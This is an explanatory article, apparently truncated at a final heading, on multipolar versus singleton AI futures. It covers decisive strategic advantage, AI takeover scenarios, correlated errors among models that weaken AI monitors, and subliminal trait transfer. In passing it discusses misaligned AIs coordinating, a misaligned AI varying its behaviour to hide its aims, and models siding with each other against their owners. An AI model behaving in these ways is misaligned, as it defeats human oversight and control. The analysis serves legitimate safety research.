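# Cognitive federalism and multipolar machine intelligence: one dominant AI or several distinct populations?

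## What do "multipolar AI" and "cognitive federalism" mean?

Multipolar AI is the usual name for a future in which several powerful AIs, or several groups that control such AIs, hold power at once and none can impose its will on all the others. The alternative is a future in which one AI, or one project that controls an AI, dominates everyone else. The difference matters a great deal because the outcome with a single dominant AI depends almost entirely on that AI's goals, while the outcome with several also depends heavily on how they treat one another.

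Cognitive federalism is a recent and rarely used label for one proposal about a future with several distinct AI populations. In this proposal, separate machine intelligences would keep their independence under shared rules, with no single point of control. Most of the debate about such a future uses the terms "multipolar", "plural" and "polytheistic" instead.

### The singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to threaten it.

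The definition covers more than machines. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human), and an "upload", a biological mind copied into a computer and enhanced, if it goes on to dominate the world. He also allowed for cases with no ruler. If every advanced culture came to hold the same values, those cultures together would count as an "agency" in his broad sense. A moral code that requires its followers to favour each other might also count. Once enough agents follow such a code and can check on each other, the holdouts gain by joining, and if the code is demanding enough, it ends up governing the whole world.

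A singleton need not be a tyranny. It could contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could set its course by vote. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise interfere so little with daily life that hardly anyone would notice it. Much later writing uses "singleton" more narrowly, to mean one all-powerful AI.

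Bostrom called all these different arrangements singletons because each could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a wasteful scramble for the resources of space. That was also his argument for wanting a singleton, provided it was a good one. His argument against was that it would concentrate the risk in one place. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better model, as neighbours can when a single state goes bad.

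Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and pointed to the long growth of social organisation from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. This argument extrapolates from the history of one planet, and he called the question open. He thought better surveillance would help a singleton to form, while wide use of cryptography would hinder the more centralised kinds.

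### From the singleton to the multipolar scenario

The 2005 note uses the phrase "multipolar world" in a passing warning about what might happen if one nation tried to create a singleton by force while its opponents had significant powers of their own. The term is common in international relations, where polarity is the number of great powers. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave both singleton and multipolar outcomes a place in the debate about AI. Its fifth chapter is about whether the front-runner in AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its eleventh covers the multipolar case.

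A decisive strategic advantage is a lead, in technology or anything else, large enough for complete world domination. The usual examples are all contestable, as the comments under Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, an instalment of an online reading group on the book, show. One participant proposed the Spanish in sixteenth-century America, where a few hundred men with better technology twice brought down an empire. Others answered that disease and large numbers of local allies explained much of the Spanish success. The same participant proposed the United States in the first year of the atomic bomb. A critic replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity to the Germans in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

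Grace's remark most relevant to AI was that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group inside the bomb project would have found it hard to dominate anything. The American case also shows that having an advantage does not mean using it to dominate. Even if the United States did hold a decisive lead in 1945, it did not conquer the world, and no singleton formed.

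The usual explanation for how a small group could gain so large a lead is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI that does the next round of improving. Suppose a model discovers a better way to train models. Its developer uses that method to train a successor, the successor discovers an even better method, and so on. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Most writers would call a takeoff that lasted a month hard or fast, and one that lasted twenty years soft or slow. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) describes two possible outcomes of a soft takeoff. Either a global hegemon still emerges, or none does and people have to work out how to live with the new machine-beings.

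*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, describes the classic story of a single winner, which links these terms in sequence. In this story, the first self-improving AI improves so quickly that it leaves behind rivals that were only slightly slower, turns its lead into a decisive strategic advantage, and becomes the singleton. If any of these steps fails, several powers may remain.

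The remaining case is a multipolar scenario, which *Superintelligence 17*, a later instalment of the reading group, defines as a situation in which no single agent takes over the world. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, a reference page on the forum where much of this debate takes place, uses nearly the same wording. This definition only rules out a takeover by a single agent, so today's world satisfies it, as would a world in which nobody ever builds a powerful AI.

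In a multipolar outcome, two or more powers with different aims persist, and none can impose its will on all the rest. For example, an American and a Chinese AI system of similar strength, each able to protect itself, might go on bargaining for decades. In a unipolar outcome, one AI, or one group controlling AI, can impose its will on all others. This would happen if a company used its AI to disable every rival's data centres and then dictated terms to governments.

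According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 17*, a multipolar scenario may arise by itself, or people may create one deliberately for safety. Forecasting it also requires knowledge of how the agents interact. The book covers the multipolar case only briefly, but according to the instalment's notes, this probably does not reflect wider agreement that a singleton is more likely or more important. *Superintelligence 17* names the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the most vocal defender of the opposite view.

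"Singleton" and "unipolar" overlap in meaning but are not synonyms. Ten independent AIs that jointly enforce a treaty would be a multipolar outcome, because none could impose its will on the other nine. But if the treaty were strict enough to steer the whole world, the arrangement would also be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, one without a ruler. This overlap arises in any proposal for a federation of machines.

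### Where "cognitive federalism" comes from

The term "cognitive federalism" has one traceable source. Mycal Terms' *Cognitive Federalism*, a glossary entry on a personal website, dates the term's first use to 2025 and defines it as the only stable constitutional architecture for civilisation in the age of AI. Its five components are federated inference (running models both locally and globally), tripartite identity (the state, the market and peers each vouch for a person's identity), a negotiated topology with no single point of control, reversible rights to computing power, and treaties between models with escalation clauses that humans can read.

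The same list appears in Tinkering with Time, Tech, and Culture's *Negotiated Reality and the Fight for Civilizational Trajectory*, the last essay in a four-part blog series on what its author calls the Substrate War. The "substrate" is the layer of technology that determines which identities are real, which facts survive and who may act. The essay's case for "only stable" is a list of five rival endgames with a verdict of a few words on each. In these verdicts, pure centralisation ends in permanent feudalism, pure fragmentation ends in a "Perception Cold War", and capture by politics, finance or the models themselves also fails. The essay offers no historical case and no mechanism by which these five must fail or the sixth, the proposed design, must hold. The claim of unique stability is therefore an assertion and does not support the design.

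Searches of the web and of research preprints found no other author who uses the phrase in this sense, though there may be an isolated use in the press. It is best treated as a convenient label for a question that other people put in other words, which is whether common rules could bind several independent machine powers.

The proposal's phrase "no single point of control" seems to rule out a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but treaties that bind even the strongest models on every important matter would function as one. If the treaties do not bind the strongest models, the arrangement is an ordinary multipolar world. A workable federation would presumably have rules that bind all the models on some matters and leave the rest alone.

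Cognitive federalism is also easy to confuse with "AI federalism", a much better established legal subject concerned with how human governments share the job of regulating AI. *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025), an American law review article, examines how state and federal authorities divide that work. Wu (2025), in *Techno-Federalism*, compares the United States, where the states lead and the federal government plays a smaller role, with China, where authority is more centralised but local governments have been central to carrying out AI policy and experimenting with it. He sees both countries drifting towards fragmented regulation. These questions arise whether or not AI systems ever hold power of their own. Readers can tell the two kinds of federalism apart by their members, which are states and provinces in the legal literature and machine intelligences in the Mycal proposal.

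### Other names for nearby ideas

Several writers have coined their own words for a world of many AIs, and the words carry somewhat different ideas.

- "Polytheistic AI" is the phrase of the investor Balaji Srinivasan. In Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, a podcast episode of December 2023, he set a model of many gods against the single vengeful god that he detects in fears of AI doom, and imagined each civilisation funding and running its own AI. He returned to the theme in the essay *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, where the "gods" are the many strong models already on the market. Millidge uses the same religious pair for something more demanding, a lasting balance among AIs of roughly equivalent power.
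- "Plural" is the technologist Ramez Naam's word. In *Two AI futures to choose from* he opposes a Singleton world to a Plural one, and by the latter he means that almost everyone has access to powerful AI. The Technium's *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), by the writer Kevin Kelly, also insists on "AIs, plural", but Kelly's point is about variety: language models differ from one another, and all of them differ from the systems that drive cars. One owner could have all of those.
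- "Multilarity", a play on "singularity", comes from Reilly (2026), in *The Multilarity*. It means that intelligence as a whole grows at a superhuman rate while no single agent, model, operator or lineage (a line of models with common ancestry) holds the frontier.

Reilly's text is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the body that writes the internet's technical standards. It has no formal standing with that body, and the rules allow people to cite it only as work in progress. Reilly distinguishes his idea from a multipolar takeoff, in which the parties stay separate because they are roughly equal in strength. He argues that this equality decays as soon as one party gains a durable lead. He would instead base plurality on properties that outsiders can verify, so that a small participant could stay independent beside a very large one. He also distinguishes his idea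 from federation in software engineering, where many operators run compatible programs that often all descend from the same code.

### What polarity counts

Writers use these terms to count different things. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper that models how likely each outcome is, counts superintelligences. The outcome is unipolar if one superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* applies the same adjectives to organisations and armed powers. By that measure the world is already multipolar, because many rivals hold weapons that could destroy civilisation. In *The Singleton Paradox*, an article about war, a superior military AI is a singleton for whichever nation or group builds it.

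Counting AIs, companies or states can give different numbers. Suppose three companies in one country each train a leading model, and the government can take command of all three at any time. There are then three AIs and three companies but one state. Now suppose a single company sells the same model to the armies of two hostile states. If the copies follow their generals, the generals are the powers to count, but if the copies follow aims that they all acquired in training, a single AI is acting on both sides.

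Much of the apparent disagreement about polarity is of this sort. Srinivasan observes that many factions have models of similar ability and concludes that we should expect a balance of power. Bostrom's hypothesis is about who will eventually be at the top of the world order. They do disagree about the future, but today's crowded market can't settle that disagreement, because it is compatible with a singleton emerging later or not.

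Bargains between AIs make it even harder to count separate powers. Millidge classes the scenario *AI 2027* as monotheistic, although in one version, by his account, the leading American AI forms a coalition with its Chinese rival and they split the world. Whether they remain two powers after the deal depends on whether each keeps its own aims and could break the deal.

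## When are several AI systems distinct populations?

A company can run a million copies, or instances, of one model at the same time. If all of them have the same aims and obey the same people, they may amount to one party. A population is a set of AI instances that share an origin, aims or a controller closely enough to act as one party. Instances that share one of these do not always share the others, so the number of populations depends heavily on whether we count by origin, aims or control.

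### From the single copy to the coalition

Counting instances would probably give a number in the millions today, with almost every chatbot conversation counted as a separate power. Copies of the same model have identical parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and differ only in the text they are processing. Counting them separately would still be right if each copy cared mainly about its own survival, since two identical copies could then fight over the last free computer. Philosophers call such preferences indexical because their content depends on who holds them, just as the meaning of "I" depends on who says it.

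If every model counted as a distinct population, there would be thousands. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) mentions a single leaderboard with over 2,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But this count lists closely related models separately. For example, when a Llama model that handles images and an earlier text-only Llama both got an exam question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, probably because the developer built the later model on the earlier one.

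Counting lineages would group such relatives together, along with models that learned from each other's outputs. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) sorts 67 models then on the market, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 down to small free ones, into 21 families. The true number of lineages could be lower, because companies rarely publish what they trained their models on. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no public link between the two. An unannounced common origin would explain the match, but nobody has confirmed one.

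Another natural way to separate populations is by developer, since a developer can retrain its models or switch them off. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) tested models from 11 vendors in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, which gives some idea of how many developers there are, though their sample was not a census. Developers lose some control when they release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because they can't recall the copies.

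Someone other than the vendors may give the models their instructions. The 11 vendors come from three countries, so if governments can commandeer the models on their territory, the count falls to three. If each model faithfully follows the instructions of whichever customer is using it, the count rises to the number of customers. To choose between these figures, we would need to know whose instructions a model follows when its user, developer and government want different things.

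The largest candidate unit is the coalition, a group of parties that have agreed to act together and keep to the agreement. The count can change without any change to the machines. If two governments merged their AI programmes, there would be one fewer power, even if every model stayed the same.

### Three tests of distinctness

For any two systems, we can ask whether their aims differ, whether their errors are independent, and whether they can act against one another, rather than picking one unit for all purposes.

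Two systems have different aims if one would work for some outcome that the other would work to prevent. Their errors are independent if each is equally likely to fail whether or not the other has. They can act against one another if each has enough computing power, access and protection to resist the other's attempts to stop it. A system with different aims that runs entirely on its rival's servers does not meet this last condition.

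Suppose two law firms on opposite sides of a case use copies of the same model. The copies pass the test of different aims, at least as long as they follow instructions, because each argues for its own client. They also pass the test of opposition, because they can oppose each other in court. But they fail the test of independent errors, because if the model misreads a statute, both briefs will misread it in the same way and neither side will notice.

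Suppose an air force installs two flight-control systems that separate teams built from scratch, so that one can take over if the other breaks. Their faults rarely coincide, but both obey the same commanders and neither would act against the other. These systems pass the test of errors but fail the other two.

Which test matters depends on why we are counting. Polarity is about who can impose their will on whom, so it depends on aims and the ability to resist. By that standard, the law firms' copies are on two sides, and the air force's two systems are on one. Independent errors matter because people often hope to use one AI to check another. For a second opinion, the air force's two systems would be much better than the law firms' two copies.

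### The argument that advanced AIs will be alike

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AIs will mostly resemble one another. Training a model costs far more than running it, so whoever trains the first advanced AI can afford to run many copies. Most organisations would find it cheaper to buy or license that AI than to train a rival. A government that refuses to depend on a foreign model would probably copy the method that already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. And if developers use the first AI to help build its successors, the successors would probably inherit its alignment, meaning how well its aims fit those of the people it is meant to serve.

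Hubinger treated this similarity as separate from the number of powers. He thought it quite plausible that many organisations could each run their own AIs, with none dominant, while all of those AIs had much the same design and alignment. In such a world, aligned AIs would seldom face misaligned ones, because either nearly all AIs would be aligned or nearly none would. Misaligned AIs could also coordinate easily because they would be so similar. The alignment of the first advanced system would therefore matter enormously, even if progress were slow and power widely spread.

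Critics replied that AIs can be alike in some respects and different in others. Companies may all use the same algorithms but fine-tune their models (train them further for particular uses) on very different data. Small differences in that data, or in the random numbers that start a training run, might give the models different values. Humans, for example, have nearly the same genes and brains but still disagree about politics and religion and go to war over them. Even exact copies of an AI could come into conflict if each favoured itself.

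Hubinger answered that fine-tuning matters only until a system is general enough to do almost anything. After that, he expected further training to direct the system to a particular task without changing whether it is aligned. The disagreement is therefore largely about when aims form. There will be few distinct sets of aims if they form in the long training that few organisations can afford, but there could be a great many if cheap later training can change them. Measurements of today's models bear on this only indirectly, because they mostly record the models' answers rather than their aims.

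### Do models make the same mistakes?

Agreement on correct answers is weak evidence that two AI systems are alike, since two students who have never met will both write that seven times eight is 56. Researchers therefore look mainly at wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from the Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. Helm's questions have three wrong options, so random picking would produce a match one third of the time, but the models matched 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, and there the models matched 42% of the time, against a chance rate of about 13%.

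Sharing a developer raised the match by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on Helm, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8 on the Hugging Face questions. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these other similarities.

However, people who sat the same exam separately would also agree on wrong answers more often than if they had picked at random, because exam writers design some wrong options to be tempting. Some of the excess agreement therefore reflects the questions rather than anything the models have in common.

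Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so on questions with two options they agree 82% of the time by luck alone. The measure takes the agreement beyond luck and divides it by the most there could have been:

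(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually agreed on 91% of these questions, the score would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version, called CAPA, also handles questions with more options. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was.

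Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose clearly with ability. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions and did not establish what causes the convergence.

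These two studies used models that are now old, but work from 2026 finds overlap in other tasks too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, partly because the models shared misconceptions and perhaps also because a plain vote lets several weak models outvote a strong one. Still, at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the models did not all know the same things.

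*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. The paper compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, and describes the three models as in effect "a single oracle with noise". The human range comes from earlier research on crowds, which did not use the same questions.

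The developer's influence is less clear. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images, and found a correlation of 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate unfamiliar quantities, and found that models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than other models. The raw correlation between models in that study was 0.83, but a few very large quantities inflated it, and more robust methods gave about 0.65. Using models from several developers seems to add some independence, but much less than the number of developers suggests.

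### How many independent systems do several models make?

A standard formula turns a correlation into a count. Suppose n systems each estimate some quantity, their errors are equally large, and the errors of any two have the same correlation r. If we average the n estimates, the variance of the average (a measure of how widely it scatters around the truth) is

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

where v is the variance of a single system's error. The average of m fully independent systems would have a variance of v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent systems:

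m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For example, with five systems and r = 0.6, the formula gives 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. Averaging these five would reduce random error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent systems.

Adding more systems barely increases the effective number, which approaches 1 / r as n grows. When r is 0.6, that limit is 1.67, so even a million systems would have an effective number below two. For perfect copies, r is 1 and the effective number is exactly one. The table shows the effective number for five systems at correlations from several studies.

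| Correlation taken from | r | Five systems are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent systems | 0 | 5 |
| Human forecasters, midpoint of the range in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Image models of different families in *Hidden Clones* | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| Small models in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.65 | 1.4 |
| Three chatbots' forecasts in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.77 | 1.2 |

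These rows are not strictly comparable, because the studies gave their models different tasks and did not all define errors the same way. A correlation that holds for exam questions may also be quite wrong for other fields, such as computer security.

The formula assumes that every pair of systems is equally alike. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes one way this could happen, with a single factor shared by all the models and separate noise in each. Real models come in families, so some pairs are more alike than others. *Hidden Clones* used a method that accounts for the whole pattern of correlations, and found that its 17 models were worth 2.86 independent voters. The simple formula with r = 0.55 would give about 1.7. Most of the gap arises because the *Hidden Clones* method in effect squares each correlation, which makes moderate ones count for less. No single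 effective number is correct, and a figure such as 1.5 is only a rough guide.

An average correlation also doesn't show how often all the systems fail at once. Suppose five AI monitors each miss one attempted sabotage in ten. All five will miss the same attempt once in 100,000 times if their errors are independent, and once in ten if they are perfect copies. Between these extremes, the rate depends on whether the errors cluster on the same few cases. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* suggests that they do. It tested 15 leading models, and all of them failed on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in a harder set, about 3% in both. A single-factor statistical model fitted to the average correlation had predicted a far lower rate. The gap remained when the test included only one model from each provider's family. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because there were so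 few joint failures, but 3% is too high to ignore if one model is supposed to catch another's mistakes.

Above all, the effective number measures only errors. The two law firms' copies would score exactly one, although they are working against each other.

### Do models write the same things?

Models might differ more on questions that, unlike exam questions, have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They then used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers, to score how close the answers were in meaning.

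Pairs of different models gave answers with an average similarity of between 71% and 82%. DeepSeek-V3, from China, and GPT-4o, from the United States, reached 81%. Both produced phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues suggested that the developers might share data sources, or that some models might have learned from text that other models wrote, but they could not check because so much about the training is secret.

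Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argued that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Any two slogans for an iPhone case will have something in common. The original comparison was with answers to unrelated requests, which score close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as convergence.

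Some convergence remained under this stricter comparison, as the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The river also appeared in 80.5% of the 750 time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, so users can reduce some of the sameness. They conclude that the published evidence does not establish the hivemind, and that it may or may not be real.

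Two papers from 2026 add a human comparison, which the debate had lacked. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested 23 models in 13 languages. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for two answers from different models, so switching models adds some variety. But different models were more alike than different people were. The study had only about three human authors to compare with each model.

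Nakayashiki and Watanabe collected 2,523 sets of highlights that readers had made in 120 web documents for their own reasons, unaware that they would be part of any comparison. They had models pick out sentences from the same documents. On a scale where higher means more agreement, the typical pair of models scored 0.093, compared with a human baseline of 0.040. Agreement was about three times as high between models from 2026 (0.178) as between models from 2024 (0.056). The smallest models agreed with each other only about as much as readers did.

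This is probably the best evidence that the 2025 trend has continued in newer models, because the human readers had no instructions that might have made them behave alike. Some of the difference may arise because readers highlight for many different purposes, while every model was doing the same job. But that would not explain why models from 2026 agree so much more than models from 2024.

### Can one model pass its traits to another?

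If one model can change another through innocent-looking text, two populations might become more alike without anyone intending it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reported such an effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats, although its fine-tuning data never mentioned them.

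Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the teacher and the student to share a base model. That would make lineage important to the counting of populations, since relatives could influence each other through a channel that barely reaches outsiders. Later experiments mostly agree about the importance of a common base but dispute whether it is necessary:

- In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model that loved cats wrote one million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student, from another developer's family, did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. The researchers ran each setting only once, although smaller repeat runs showed the same gap.
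- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that two versions of the same OLMo model carried related traces of a trait in their number sequences. Models of different families did not.
- *Beyond Owls* (2026) moved from tastes to abilities. A newer model, Qwen3.6, became better at counting letters after training on ordinary answers from a teacher that had practised this. A Nemotron student, which has a different base, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a comparison student whose teacher had not practised.
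- *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied what the two models had in common and found that transfer does not require the same starting parameters, training data, size or architecture. It used models that had not yet received any training as chatbots.

Transfer across families therefore seems possible but usually much weaker than within them. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reviews earlier work suggesting that transfer may be easier through ordinary language than through numbers, and models process far more language than number lists.

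Even among related models, the effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues tried to pass on a liking for wolves. The student's rate of naming wolves rose from about 9% to as much as 98% when the same short opening instruction was used in training and testing, but reached only about 13% when they left the instruction out of the test. In their experiments, the effect also depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model, and vanished when they retrained all of the parameters. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, however, reports transfer without LoRA. The two studies used different models, which may explain the conflict.

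This research also bears on the argument about when aims form. A brief, inexpensive round of training can give a student a love of cats that unaltered copies of its base model lack. This gives some support to the critics who expected small differences in training to matter. But a favourite animal is very different from a goal that a model would pursue against opposition, and a preference that disappears when the instructions change is a poor proxy for a lasting aim.

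### How far do similar outputs show shared aims?

AI models can appear to favor their relatives because they make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate. Shared mistakes are a simpler explanation than loyalty, and Kim and colleagues give it for the same pattern in their own data. A judge that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer as correct in any model's work, and related models are more likely to give that answer.

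Uncoordinated systems can still produce results that resemble those of a coordinated plan. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random and independently. Many of the rejected applicants may have been weak candidates whom any competent judge would turn down. But applicants whom the models misjudged in the same way would face something like a blacklist, even though no one intended one.

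Researchers also interpret convergence differently depending on what they think intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts "realists", who see intelligence as one universal capacity, with "pluralists", who see it as many capacities, each specific to a particular setting. Realists take models that improve across many tasks to be approaching the same optimum, while pluralists are more likely to think that developers have optimised for the same benchmarks. Neither interpretation implies that the models have the same goals.

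Experiments on preferences come closer to measuring aims but still don't measure them directly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual teachers in these experiments all favour the topic being tested, such as owls. When the student then mentions owls more often, it may have acquired the teacher's liking for them, or it may just have become more likely to bring them up, without liking them. A teacher that hated owls would help distinguish the two.

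Similarity is still some evidence of shared aims, though weak, because the data and methods that give models the same errors probably also shape what they pursue. If misalignment is a kind of training error, five companies that use similar methods may be making far fewer than five independent attempts to avoid it. The measurements support this part of Hubinger's argument best. But the correlations above come from exam questions, forecasts and pictures, and we can't assume that alignment failures are correlated to the same degree.

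Different outputs don't prove different aims either. A single model can play a cheerful tutor in one conversation and a stern lawyer in another, and a misaligned AI would have good reason to vary its behaviour. The most direct evidence would come from giving two models something to gain at each other's expense and seeing whether each pursues its own side's interest, even when the other offers a deal. Two models that compete hard would count as distinct populations even if they score 0.9 for similarity, and two that reliably side with each other against their owners would count as one even if they share few errors.

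## What would a world of several populations look like?

Writers who doubt that a single AI will dominate disagree about what would happen instead. Some describe a handful of machine powers that watch one another closely, and others describe billions of programs trading in a market. These worlds differ in what their units are, how many there are, what keeps order among them and what place people have. Some could turn out to be one system built from many parts rather than several separate powers.

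### A few AIs or very many

Millidge places worlds with many AIs on a sliding scale. One end is an "AI-oligopoly", in which a small number of distinct AIs compete in a fairly stable balance. The other end is a "fully diluted" world, with almost infinitely many AIs, hardly any of which matter individually.

An oligopoly might consist of five AIs, each with its own data centres and each strong enough to do serious damage to an attacker. Every AI would know the other four individually, remember how they had behaved and plan around their likely reactions. Order would come from deals, threats and alliances. People might own the AIs, or they might have to accept whatever the five agreed among themselves.

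A fully diluted world could arise through copying. An AI that earns enough to rent a second computer can run a copy of itself there, the copy can do the same, and the population can keep growing until it uses all the available energy. This limit is called Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that human populations grow until food runs short. In the milder version, the AIs form an organised society with a market economy. In the harsher version, AIs that put everything into copying themselves crowd out those that spend anything on other goals, such as helping people.

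Even in a fully diluted world, there could be few populations. Millidge suggests that AIs might exchange parts of their minds directly, such as trained parameters, much as bacteria pass genes to one another. A useful trait could then spread quickly through billions of AIs and make them more alike.

### An economy of copied people

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is probably the most detailed description of a crowded world. An "em" is an emulation of a particular human brain. Engineers would make one by scanning the brain in fine detail and simulating its cells on a computer. The software would think and feel much as the original person did.

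Hanson assumes that ems arrive in a competitive world with little regulation, and applies ordinary economics. Employers want the most productive workers and can copy them for little more than the price of a computer, so nearly all ems descend from perhaps a thousand people or fewer. Whenever a job pays more than it costs to run an em, someone makes another copy to do it, which pushes wages down close to the running cost. The economy doubles every month or so. Biological humans can't compete for work, so they live on what they own, such as land and shares.

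Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects members of a clan to trust each other more than outsiders. If clan members always sided with each other, a world with many billions of ems would contain at most about a thousand populations. But if copies working for rival firms were loyal to their employers, each firm would count as a separate power.

Hanson predicts a market of brain emulations, or ems, largely because he assumes competition among many employers and investors from the start. Emulation alone doesn't lead to several powers, since an em is much the same thing as an upload, which Bostrom lists as a possible singleton.

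Millidge thinks AI minds are more likely than ems. This seems right, since nobody has emulated a human brain, while language models already do a lot of office work. But Hanson's argument about wages doesn't depend on ems, and would apply to any worker that employers can copy cheaply.

### Services rather than agents

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a world in which extremely capable AI need not act as an agent with lasting goals of its own. He calls this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating text. A translation service might know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology, because such knowledge improves translation, but it would use that knowledge only to translate.

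CAIS also includes services that build and test new services when someone needs one that doesn't exist. Drexler argues that AI can gradually take over the tasks that make up AI research, as it can other tasks, so AI progress can speed itself up without any system rewriting itself. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, he said that "comprehensive" in CAIS corresponds to "general" in "artificial general intelligence". Agents are among the products of such a technology, but they don't drive it.

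People stay in charge in this world. Drexler accepts that competition could push people to let AI make rapid tactical decisions, but he thinks quality matters more than speed in strategy. A system that could make an excellent strategic decision could also suggest several excellent options, and senior decision-makers would probably choose to keep their authority.

One objection is that some people would pay a lot for an agent that makes money with almost no supervision, which a collection of bounded services doesn't quite offer. Drexler agrees that advanced services would make powerful agents easier to build, including dangerous ones. He replies that these agents would enter a world that already had highly capable services, some of which could provide security against them.

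CAIS is compatible with almost any number of powers. Drexler thinks that automated research could be centralised or decentralised, and that accelerating progress could strongly concentrate capabilities. If one company owned every important service, the world could be unipolar even if its AI consisted of thousands of separate programs. Services with no aims of their own don't count as powers, so we would count the people and organisations that direct them.

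### Patchwork general intelligence

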